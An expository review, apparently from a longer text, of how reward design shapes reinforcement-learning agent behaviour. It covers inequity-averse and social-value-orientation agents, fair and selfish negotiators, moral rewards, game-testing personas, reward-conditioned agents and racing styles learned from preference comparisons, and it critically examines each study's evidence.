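In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with β = 0.5 and α = 0 should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 points but puts the agent 4 points ahead, so its reward is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, less than the 3 it gets for cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An experimenter who tested this agent only against defectors could not tell it from a selfish one.

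Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two grid games that last 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, but apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby body of water, and an agent has to leave the apples to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and never grow back in an area picked bare. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50.

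Players seldom collect apples on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

in which γ is the discount factor and λ another number that makes old rewards fade. This also explains how a small weight can have a large effect. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the total shrank by 3 per cent per step, an agent that collected one apple while the others collected none would pay 0.05 on the first step, slightly less on the next, and so on. Its penalties would add up to about 1.7, more than the apple was worth.

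| | Agents with guilt | Agents with envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain in group reward when all five have it | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain when all five have it | Larger gain, even when only one of five has it |

Ordinary selfish agents failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. Adding guilt to the reward improved cooperation in Cleanup, and adding envy improved it in Harvest. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its advantage over the others by cleaning, which grows apples for them, and two of the five agents did most of this work. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, and envious agents brought this about by fining those who took too many. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines, and a designer who wanted a prosocial group might not expect agents to behave this way.

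When Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the social reward works partly as an early warning, because unequal shares show up at once while the damage from overharvesting comes late. Hughes and colleagues do not state in the text how many training runs the comparisons rest on, so the smaller differences, such as the effect of guilt in Harvest, are hard to judge.

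A calculation in their appendix explains why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn *c*, defectors earn a larger amount *d*, and a share *f* of a large group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group average by *f*(*d* − *c*). If guilt has a total weight *w*, defecting is worth

$$d - w f (d - c)$$

which is less than *c* only when *wf* is greater than 1. With a weight of 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating before guilt makes cooperation worthwhile.

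Three simpler games gave more direct evidence. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button to give apples away, have extra apples delivered to the other room, or destroy the other agent's apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons. Agents with guilt pressed the two giving buttons significantly more often than selfish agents did, even when this could only reduce their own supply. Agents with envy pressed the destructive button, which gained them no apples. Button presses do not appear in the reward function, so they are an independent measure of behaviour, and they fit the labels "guilt" and "envy". The results show that the rewards have recognisable effects in several games, but not that a single trained agent would behave the same way in different games.

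### A target share of the reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how a person prefers to divide benefits between themselves and others. They expressed the division as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad\qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert$$

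The angle is the arctangent of the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own reward. If an agent earns 3, the angle is 45° when the others average 3 and about 18° when they average 1. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between this angle and its target, θ_SVO. McKee and colleagues call a target of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic.

The 0° agent's name makes it sound less competitive than it is. For a given reward of its own, its penalty grows as the others earn more, so it does best when they earn nothing. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent to what the others earn. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a competitive orientation as wanting to maximise the difference between one's own outcome and others', which the 0° reward partly encourages.

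The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Each population had 30 agents, which played in randomly drawn groups of five. McKee and colleagues trained four populations per game at each of the three targets. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, in which targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total reward, its spread between populations, and an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same.

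| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 ± 102 | 0.90 | −10 ± 12 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 ± 52 | 0.97 | 1 ± 2 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 ± 248 | 0.29 | 564 ± 235 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 ± 233 | 0.76 | 1,939 ± 561 | 0.87 |

Altruistic populations earned far more than individualistic ones in both games, and the gap was much larger than the variation between populations. The difference between individualistic and prosocial populations was much less clear. In Cleanup, the prosocial agents preferred equal shares but collected almost nothing because they failed to keep the river clean.

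The altruistic populations had surprisingly low equality. Each agent was rewarded for what the others received, but some agents still had to collect the apples. Most of the thirty agents settled into supporting the group, while a few specialised in taking apples and looked selfish, even though all thirty had exactly the same reward function.

McKee and colleagues chose the weight *w* for each game in a way that favours the altruists. They found the value at which altruistic populations earned the most, then used it for every population. Populations with other targets might have performed better with a different weight.

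"Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning" concluded that mixed populations learn more broadly useful behaviour than uniform ones. The median agent's reward was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 and 4.2 in Cleanup. But the mixed and uniform populations also had different average target angles, so mixing may not explain the whole difference. At 45°, the only average they shared, the advantage of mixing was small compared with the spread. Total reward there was 764 ± 236 for mixed populations and 666 ± 52 for uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 6 ± 7 and 1 ± 2 in Cleanup. The mixed populations did best at 75°, where there was no uniform population to compare them with.

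The most useful test of behaviour compared agents within two mixed populations, one per game, over 100 episodes each. The agents in each population had different targets but drew their partners from the same pool, so differences between them are easier to attribute to their own rewards. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread out the harvesting. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and went to clean while apples were still in view. All four relationships were statistically significant, and none of the four behaviours appears in the reward function. McKee and colleagues chose both populations at random from those with high rewards, so the results may not hold in populations that failed to cooperate.

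### Selfish and fair negotiators

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied an agent's reward and its training partner separately. Their agents negotiated in English over how to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both earned 0 if they failed to agree.

The selfish agents received their own points as reward. The fair agents received a Fehr-Schmidt reward with both weights at 0.75:

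$$U_i = x_i - 0.75\,\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert$$

An 8–2 deal is worth 8 to a selfish agent and 3.5 to a fair one, which would prefer a 5–5 split.

For each reward, the researchers trained one agent with each of three partners. The first partner, a model that imitated human negotiators, was very agreeable because about 80 per cent of the dialogues it learned from had ended in a deal. In one sample conversation it accepted a division worth 0 points to itself and 8 to its opponent. The other two partners were the selfish and fair agents that had trained against this model. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six agents.

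| Agent's reward | Training partner | Human's points | Agent's points | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |

On average, people earned more points with fair agents (5.73) than with selfish ones (5.16), as their labels suggest, and they liked the fair agents more. However, people earned the most with the selfish agent that had trained with another selfish agent. Its lead over the fair agents is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, but people clearly earned more with it than with the other two selfish agents.

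Chawla and colleagues attribute this to failed negotiations during training. An agent has no reason to compromise with a partner that accepts almost anything, but it does with a stubborn partner, because it earns nothing if the two have not agreed after 20 messages. Even in the conversations that ended in a deal, people earned 6.85 points with this agent and about 6 with the other selfish ones, so it had learned more than how to avoid failed negotiations.

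The fair reward may also have discouraged some agents from making better deals. In one conversation the selfish agent earned 7 points and the human earned 10. Under the fair formula, that deal scores 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, while a 6–6 split scores 6, even though the 7–10 deal gives both sides more points. The formula rewards equality rather than helping the other person, so a designer who wants generous behaviour may get less of it this way.

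The human trials don't show how stable these differences are, since they used one trained agent for each combination of reward and partner.

### Moral rewards

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both depend on how much each player earns, but a moral rule can also concern the action itself. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave simple learning agents rewards based on several moral theories and had them play repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other two-player games. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, named after the view that morality consists of duties, penalized an agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

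With the payoffs used above, the utilitarian reward makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Cooperating gives a total of 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting gives 4 and 2. The deontological reward on its own favours cooperating with a partner that has just cooperated, but favours neither action after the partner has defected. With a partner that always cooperates, the two agents should behave the same way.

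The same researchers later applied these rewards to a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They trained it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and tested it on other games of the same general form. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of the new games. They also found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

How much this reveals about what the model learned depends on the new game. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, so a utilitarian model, which maximises the players' total reward, would act the same as a model that has only learned to choose "cooperate". A better test is a game in which both players earn most by choosing the action that counted as defection in training. The utilitarian model should switch to that action, while a model that had only learned to choose "cooperate" would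 not.

### Separating an agent's reward from its partners' behaviour

The simplest way to remove the influence of partners is to let one player make all the decisions. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides (2021) did this in *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents* with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide tokens with another. The value of a token to each player varied over 11 decisions. One agent's reward was the share it kept. Another's was highest when both players received equal value, so if a token was worth 1 point to the agent and 3 to the other player, the agent did best by keeping three quarters of the tokens. A third agent earned the most reward by giving everything away when tokens were worth more to the other player and keeping everything when they were worth less.

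In this setting, an agent's best choice follows directly from its own reward. Because the reward specifies the division almost exactly, a correct division shows little more than that training succeeded. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides also asked people to judge the agents in a game, and these judges found altruistic behaviour more believable than selfish behaviour.

Most games of interest have other active players, and these can change what an agent learns even when its reward stays the same. Tampuu and colleagues compared two *Pong* agents trained with the ordinary competitive reward, one against another learning agent and the other against the game's built-in opponent. After equal amounts of training, the first beat the second by an average of 21–2. They also tested both agents against four versions of a simple ball-following program. The first beat three of them and lost narrowly to the strongest,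 while the second lost to all four. The second agent had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent that these programs did not share.

An agent's behaviour can depend on its partner as well as its reward function, even when all agents have the same goal. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) studies a cooking game in which two players share one team reward. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop rigid habits that work badly with other partners. The researchers trained an agent to recognise a partner's style and respond to it, so its behaviour could change during an episode while the reward function stayed fixed. Counts of how often such an agent fetches ingredients or delivers meals would therefore partly reflect its partner's style.

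A comparison can give agents with different rewards the same partners, then repeat the test with other partners. Chawla and colleagues did this with their negotiators, running 388 conversations for every pairing of the six agents. The two selfish agents that had seldom met resistance in training took advantage of fair partners. When they faced each other or a copy of themselves, they often failed to agree and both sides scored very little. The selfish agent that had trained with a selfish partner scored well across the pairings, and its partners also scored high.

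## Game-testing agents trained to play in different styles

Video game studios test their games by having people play them, which is slow and expensive. An agent trained only to win could take over some of this work, but it tends to play in one way. Designers want agents that play like different kinds of player, because a level that is easy for a player who keeps a distance may be very hard for one who charges in. The behaviour of other learning agents complicated the social dilemmas, but it is less of a problem here because most game-testing agents face scripted opponents.

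### Procedural personas

In game design, a persona is a type of player, such as one who hunts monsters or collects treasure. A designer builds a procedural persona by training an agent on a utility function instead of the game's own reward. The function assigns a number to each event that this type of player would care about. Christoffer Holmgård and colleagues built four personas for a simple dungeon game in 2014 and found that they resembled human players acceptably well. In one recorded game, though, an agent that acted at random matched the human player most closely.

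In *Playtesting*, Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can trained personas on a grid level with monsters, treasures and several exits. The monster killer received a reward of 1 for each monster it killed and 0.5 for leaving by an exit. The treasure collector received 1 for each treasure and 0.5 for leaving, and the completionist received 1 for each monster or treasure. All three lost 1 if they died. They trained each persona with a standard algorithm, then again with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.

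| Persona | Standard training | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Monster killer | 1 monster, 1 treasure | 2 monsters, 0 treasures |
| Treasure collector | 1 monster, 1 treasure | 0 monsters, 3 treasures |
| Completionist | 1 monster, 1 treasure | 2 monsters, 3 treasures |

With standard training, three different reward functions gave identical results, probably because training was incomplete and not because they shared a best policy. The agents had learned to take an exit four squares from the start. Adding an exploration bonus raised the monster killer's undiscounted total from 1.5 to 2.5 and the treasure collector's from 1.5 to 3.5, so the original agents had missed better play under their own rewards. All three personas received the same kind of bonus, so the bonus alone cannot explain why they then behaved differently.

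Different personas can also get the same results on a level. On a map in the shooter *Doom*, one completionist was supposed to stop fighting when its health fell to half, and another was supposed to stop only after killing every monster and taking every treasure. Both killed six monsters and took two treasures. Ariyurek and colleagues suggest that the level may have been too easy for the difference to matter.

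### One agent with adjustable reward weights

Training a separate agent for each persona takes time, and a designer who dislikes the result has to change the reward and start again. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, trained a single agent that can switch between styles. Two of the researchers worked at the studio Ubisoft. In their turn-based game, the agent controls three heroes against five scripted enemies for at most ten turns. Its reward is

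$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\theta_i$$

where θᵢ measures an event and *wᵢ* is its weight. The seven events are stabbing an enemy, shooting an enemy, hitting a cover by mistake, blocking an attack with a shield, taking damage, the distance between the heroes at the end of each turn, and winning.

Before each training game, the program draws all seven reward weights at random from fixed ranges, such as −1 to 3 for stabbing and 0 to 20 for winning, and includes them in the agent's observation. The agent can therefore learn to stab when the stabbing weight is high and to avoid stabbing when it is negative. After training, a designer can change the agent's style by changing the weights, without retraining it. Researchers call this method reward conditioning.

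The researchers chose weights for six styles, plus a seventh setting that rewarded only winning, and ran 500 games with each.

| Style | Stabs | Shots | Distance between heroes | Heroes' health lost | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (prefers the knife) | 13.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 92% | 45% |
| Sniper (prefers the rifle) | 0.4 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 86% | 67% |
| Grouped | 8.1 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 84% | 72% |
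| Scattered | 7.1 | 9.0 | 16.6 | 82% | 41% |
| Safe | 8.5 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 50% | 88% |
| Damage | 7.4 | 10.7 | 7.4 | 83% | 82% |
| Win only | 7.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 64% | 92% |

Most styles stand out on the measure their reward weights target, but the damage style does not. Enemies lost 97 per cent of their health against the damage-style agent and 98 per cent against the agent rewarded only for winning, since an agent wins by killing all the enemies.

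Nearly all these measures were themselves part of the reward. The distance between heroes was an exception for the contact and sniper styles, because both gave it a weight of zero. Sniper teams still spread out more than contact teams (8.7 squares against 5.6), and they also did so when the researchers trained a separate agent for each style (9.3 against 7.3). The preference for knife or rifle therefore affected how the whole team moved. This is modest evidence of a broader style, because the researchers trained each agent only once.

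The separately trained grouped agent played 38 per cent of its games to the turn limit, ending in a draw, which was not intended. It received a reward at the end of every turn for keeping its heroes together. It won 44 per cent of its games, compared with 72 per cent for the configurable agent set to the same weights. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest that the configurable agent learned to collect the rewards for both grouping and winning because winning was worth much more in some of its training games. The configurable agent took 15 hours to train, compared with 105 for the seven separate agents.

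To show that the agent could produce styles between these extremes, they ran 20,000 more games with random weights and plotted each behaviour against its own weight. The curves changed gradually, and the trend continued somewhat beyond the range used in training. These curves don't establish a continuum, because each point averages over games in which the other six weights varied. If the agent switched abruptly from rifle to knife at a stabbing weight of 1 in some games and 2 in others, the average amount of stabbing would still rise gradually. Testing for a continuum would require changing one weight while keeping the others fixed.

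### Targets taken from human players

Reward weights don't describe how a real player behaves, so to imitate a player who fires twice per turn, a designer would have to find a combination of weights that happens to produce that behaviour. In a second study, *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022), Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble replaced the weights with targets for five behaviours: shots, stabs, healing, shield use and shots made with a temporary power boost.

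They set each target as a number of standard deviations from the human average on the same level. A target of −1, for instance, means 1.5 shots per turn on a level where players average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.5 on a level where they average 3 with the same standard deviation. The agent received reward for moving closer to its target during the game and a penalty for any distance left at the end.

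The human data came from 25 people who each played the same levels. The researchers used seven levels for training and kept two for testing. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the spread of behaviour among agents and players. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Divergence from human players | Training levels | New levels |
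|---|---|---|
| Agent with human-based targets | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Agent with reward weights | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Agent rewarded only for winning | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The targets made the agent play more like people on the training levels, where the reward used human data, but this advantage almost disappeared on the new levels. On another measure of divergence, the agent with targets did slightly worse on the new levels than the agent with weights (9.74 against 9.38). Two levels played by 25 people give only a rough estimate of human behaviour, so small differences between the agents are weak evidence.

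Win rates are more informative because winning was not part of the target agent's reward. The researchers sorted the players into three groups by style and gave the agent targets from each group. On the training levels, players in the three groups won 75, 95 and 87 per cent of their games, while the agent won 52, 77 and 67 per cent with the corresponding targets. The agent won less often in every group, but the groups ranked in the same order. On the new levels, the third group did worst for both, by about 25 percentage points for the players and 20 for the agent.

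### Choosing the behaviour directly

In *UBCL* (Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning), Cilan and Özgövde (2025) kept the idea of targets but used no human data for training. In their game, two teams of two collect coins and diamonds and attack each other. Diamonds are worth more than coins but appear near roaming characters that kill on contact.

Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe how an agent plays. Three are the shares of its score that come from coins, diamonds and killing opponents. The others are its total score relative to a theoretical maximum, its average distance from its teammate and the share of the map it has visited. At the start of each game, the program draws a random target *b\** for these six numbers, and the agent can see both the target and its own current values *bₜ*. Its reward at each step is

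$$r_t = \lambda\,\frac{\lVert b_{t-1}-b^*\rVert - \lVert b_t-b^*\rVert}{\lVert b^*\rVert}$$

where the double bars measure length and λ is 10. The numerator is how much closer the agent has moved to its target. Added up over a game, the intermediate distances cancel, as they did in potential-based shaping. Since all six values start at zero, the total is

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{\lVert b_T-b^*\rVert}{\lVert b^*\rVert}\right)$$

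if later rewards count in full. With a target of length 1, an agent that finishes 0.2 away receives 8 of a possible 10. Here the differences are the entire reward and not an addition to it, so the best policy is the one that finishes closest to the target.

One policy controlled all four players, each with its own target, for about 200 million steps, or 5,500 hours of play. In 1,250 test games, the policy was most accurate on score-based measures and least accurate on a player's distance from its teammate, who was pursuing a different target. Players also tended to move around the map more than their targets specified.

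Cilan and Özgövde also trained one agent with reward weights and another only to maximise its score. The score-maximising agent learned a single style, mostly collecting diamonds. On a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 games, the agent with weights stayed mainly at the edges of the range of behaviour, while the agent with targets also covered the middle. Cilan and Özgövde did not quantify this coverage, but a calculation shows why weights might produce extremes.

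Suppose an agent can divide its score freely between coins, diamonds and kills, and the weights on these shares are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Scoring only from diamonds gives a reward of 0.6, while an even split gives about 0.43. Raising the diamond weight to 0.9 leaves the best choice unchanged. No set of weights makes an even split the only best choice, because equal weights make every split equally good. A designer who wants a balanced player can instead reward the agent for matching a target split.

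All six measures are rewarded, so reaching the targets does not show whether the "offensive" agent is aggressive in any other way. Cilan and Özgövde leave a comparison with human players to future work.

### Rewards for personality traits

In *Multi-Agent System for Emulating Personality Traits Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liapis and Vlahavas (2024) tried to train agents with human personality traits. They used the OCEAN model, which describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Teams of four agents had to press two buttons, find a key and escape from a room. Besides rewards for these tasks, each agent received rewards for behaviour linked to its trait. For example, a strongly neurotic agent received extra reward for running and pushing others, and an extrovert for pushing and moving fast. The researchers adapted these links between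 traits and behaviour from HiDAC, a crowd simulation.

Each row of the table compares a team high in a trait with a team low in it.

| Trait | Escape time, high / low (seconds) | Games in which all escaped, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 505 / 411 | 37% / 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 446 / 430 | 29% / 21% |
| Extraversion | 428 / 409 | 29% / 30% |
| Agreeableness | 440 / 430 | 37% / 27% |
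| Neuroticism | 415 / 432 | 20% / 38% |

Openness had the largest effect on time, in the direction the researchers expected from agents that explore more. The paper is inconsistent about three other traits. When Liapis and Vlahavas compare their results with HiDAC, they describe extroverted, conscientious and agreeable teams as about 4 to 5 per cent faster than their opposites, but their results table shows all three as slower.

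The researchers also report that extroverts pushed about 35 per cent more, but pushing was part of their reward. Some traits changed the agent's physical settings as well as its reward. Extroverts had a higher maximum walking speed, and some other traits changed the size of the zone in which an agent registers contact with others. Differences in speed or collisions could therefore come from these settings rather than from learning.

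The project was meant to generate data for a program to infer a human player's personality from how they play. Liapis and Vlahavas left that program to future work, so they have not tested whether a trait can be recovered from gameplay, even for their own agents. A test based on push counts would mostly recover a term of the reward function, and one based on walking speed could recover a setting. A convincing test would exclude both and try to identify the trait from other behaviour, such as the order in which an agent searches the room.

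Even success on that test would not show that the program works for people. The reward functions encode the assumption that neurotic people push and panic in an escape room. A program trained on these agents would learn that assumption and could label any player who pushes as neurotic.

### Styles that are hard to write as rewards

Some researchers doubt that designers should write these reward functions. In *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, Halina and Guzdial (2022) wrote three reward functions for a fighting game and compared them with a method that rewards agents for being different from one another.

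| Hand-written agent | Win / loss | Landing a hit | Being hit | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +1000 / −1000 | +100 | 0 | −1 |
| Balanced | +1000 / −1000 | +100 | −50 | −1 |
| Counter | +1000 / −1000 | +100, only if the opponent is in the middle of a move | 0 | −1 |

Their alternative, Brisket, trains three agents together with a classifier, a network that guesses which agent would take a given action in a given situation. An agent's reward is

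$$\ln D - \ln\tfrac{1}{3}$$

where *D* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct agent. If the classifier can only guess, *D* is 1/3 and the reward is 0. If it is certain and right, the reward is about 1.1. Once the agents had become easy to tell apart, Halina and Guzdial trained each one further with a reward for winning.

The three hand-written agents all relied on uppercuts and projectiles, with small variations. The Brisket agents looked more distinct. One chained fast moves together, one rushed in and alternated high and low attacks, and one used a low sweeping kick almost all the time. The Brisket agents won 60 of their 90 matches against the hand-written agents.

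The researchers measured diversity by giving all six agents the same 10,000 situations and counting how often they chose different actions. Any two Brisket agents differed in 84 to 99 per cent of situations, and any two hand-written agents in 79 to 95 per cent. Even agents that looked alike differed in most situations, which suggests that this is a poor measure of style. The situations came from fighters acting at random, so many may never arise in the agents' own matches. The researchers also did not compare agents trained separately on the same reward, which might differ just as often.

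The similarity of the hand-written agents is less surprising because their rewards overlap. Every counter-attack is also a hit, and hits lead to wins, so one strategy that lands hits can do well under all three functions. Halina and Guzdial have shown that these rewards were too alike to produce distinct styles. Their result doesn't show that reward has little effect on style, since the differences among Brisket's agents also came from a reward.

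Designers also cannot specify the styles Brisket produces, such as a cautious opponent. Halina and Guzdial named its agents after watching them play, whereas they had chosen the "Aggressive", "Balanced" and "Counter" styles in advance. They ran Brisket only once and did not test its agents against people.

In *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues at the studio Electronic Arts argue that people can often demonstrate a style more easily than they can express it as a reward. They recorded people driving carefully and recklessly in a racing game, and jumping, zigzagging or sidestepping through a virtual city. Their method, MultiGAIL, trains a separate classifier for each style to distinguish the agent's actions from the human recordings. The agent earns more reward the more its actions resemble the recordings, and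 adjustable weights set how much each style counts.

In the city game, raising a style's weight made its typical action more common, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. The effect of mixing styles was less predictable. With full weight on both jumping and sidestepping, the agent jumped in only 4 per cent of its actions and sidestepped in 8 per cent. In the racing game, setting both weights to zero produced a mixture of careful and reckless driving, which Ahlberg and colleagues had not expected.

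Their objection is also about how designers obtain a reward, since MultiGAIL still trains its agent on one. They did not compare MultiGAIL with a hand-written reward for the same styles, though the comparison would be easy for the styles they chose. A designer could reward jumping or sidestepping directly, and could describe reckless driving as full acceleration and heavy steering, as they do. Demonstrations would have a clearer advantage for a style that players recognise immediately but nobody can define by counting actions.

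## Aggressive and cautious driving agents

Someone who can't define or demonstrate aggressive driving may still be able to say which of two recorded races looks more aggressive. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to learn two reward functions for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, one for aggressive and one for timid driving.

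### Learning a reward from comparisons

The researchers recorded 79 races by an agent that could drive in several styles. Experts watched the videos and ranked races driven in the same car from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The researchers then learned two weights in the reward function, one for the reward for gaining on nearby cars and one for the collision penalty, and left the others fixed.

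The trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, measures how well a reward function agrees with such comparisons. If there are no ties, it is

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs in which the preferred race has the higher return and *Q* is the number in which it has the lower one. A function that ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.8. The score changes only when a pair switches order, so an algorithm that learns by small adjustments gets no guidance from it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore used a smooth version, Soft-TAC, with the loss

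$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh(\Delta G)\right]$$

Here Δ*G* is the return of the preferred race minus the return of the other, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training lowers the loss by giving preferred races higher returns. The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is ln(1 + e^−Δ*G*). In the table, "pull" is the rate at which the loss falls as Δ*G* increases. A pair with a larger pull affects the weights more strongly.

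| Δ*G* | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 2.00 | almost 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Soft-TAC largely ignores pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong, while cross-entropy keeps adjusting the reward function to correct them. Ignoring these pairs helps if an expert made a mistake or judged by something the reward function cannot express, but hurts if the expert was right and training on the pair could have improved the reward function.

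In a simpler task, Muslimani and colleagues used comparisons that favoured faster laps to learn the reward weight for progress along the track. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5, because the pairs it could not fit cancelled the effect of the others. Soft-TAC produced a weight of about 7. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward lapped in 270.7 seconds on average, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default weight of 1.

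They also proved that, if the comparisons contain no errors and some reward function matches them all, the functions that do so are exactly the best solutions under Soft-TAC as the curve becomes infinitely steep. Training found no such function for either racing style. The aggressive reward functions had a TAC of 0.77, meaning they ranked about 88 per cent of pairs correctly. The timid ones scored about −0.27, or roughly 37 per cent, though agents trained on them still drove timidly. The timid score may be low because the fixed reward for progress favours fast drivers and the researchers did not allow negative weights, so the functions could not penalise overtaking.

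Closer agreement with comparisons also did not guarantee better behaviour in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a craft on a pad. The game's default reward had a TAC of 0.62, but agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. Ten reward functions learned with Soft-TAC scored between 0.81 and 0.88, and their agents succeeded 70 per cent of the time. TAC was still useful as feedback for designers. In a study of 11 practitioners who set the weights by hand, those who saw their TAC scores produced agents with a 63 per cent success rate, compared with 20 per cent for the others.

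### Aggressive and timid racing

For each racing style, Muslimani and colleagues learned reward functions from six seeds and trained a new agent on each, though an appendix lists nine evaluation seeds for the aggressive style. In the test, an agent started last and raced against 19 of the game's own drivers for three laps. Each agent drove all 552 of the game's cars, and the researchers averaged its results over the cars before comparing seeds.

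The table also includes agents trained with cross-entropy and with the default weights. Finishing places run from 0 for first to 19 for last.

| Aggressive / timid | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking attempts | 4.03 / 1.30 | 3.60 / 2.06 | 4.02 / 2.72 |
| Collisions | 24.05 / 1.00 | 18.98 / 2.47 | 9.28 / 4.40 |
| Times off the track | 7.90 / 0.61 | 3.94 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.48 |
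| Finishing place | 16.63 / 18.19 | 16.62 / 17.47 | 16.01 / 16.98 |

Under Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents tried to overtake more often than the cautious agents (t = 4.67, adjusted p = 0.002) and finished in higher positions (t = −3.67, adjusted p = 0.004). The differences in collisions and leaving the track were larger, with adjusted p-values below 0.001. These tests compare training runs rather than individual races, so they support calling the two styles distinct.

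The default reward has two values in each row because the researchers selected default agents twice, once by the criteria for aggressive agents and once by those for timid agents. The reward was the same both times. Driving style can vary between versions of a policy saved late in training, so they looked for the most aggressive or most timid version in each case. For the aggressive style, they discarded slow versions and those with few overtaking attempts. For the timid style, they kept the 15 per cent of versions with the fewest attempts.

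Selection alone therefore produced a gap of 1.30 overtaking attempts, nearly half of the 2.73 between the two Soft-TAC styles. It also produced a gap of 0.97 in finishing place, compared with 1.56 for Soft-TAC, so the results for these two measures are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Selection had much less effect on the other two measures, accounting for about 5 of the 23 extra collisions and 1.2 of the 7.3 extra times off the track. Leaving the track is the more informative of these two because neither learned weight refers to it.

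The learned weights help explain how the aggressive agents behaved. The aggressive Soft-TAC functions raised the overtaking weight from the default of 0.5 to about 2.8 and cut the collision weight from 0.5 to 0.1 or less. Compared with default agents selected for aggression, the resulting agents had 2.6 times as many collisions and left the track twice as often, but they did not attempt more overtaking or finish in better positions. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that heavy contact can spin a car round and that leaving the track slows it down.

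The cross-entropy version also removed the collision penalty, but raised the overtaking weight only to about 1.4. Its agents collided far more than the default agents but left the track about as often. Removing the penalty therefore probably caused the extra collisions, while the other version's larger overtaking weight probably caused its agents' extra time off the track.

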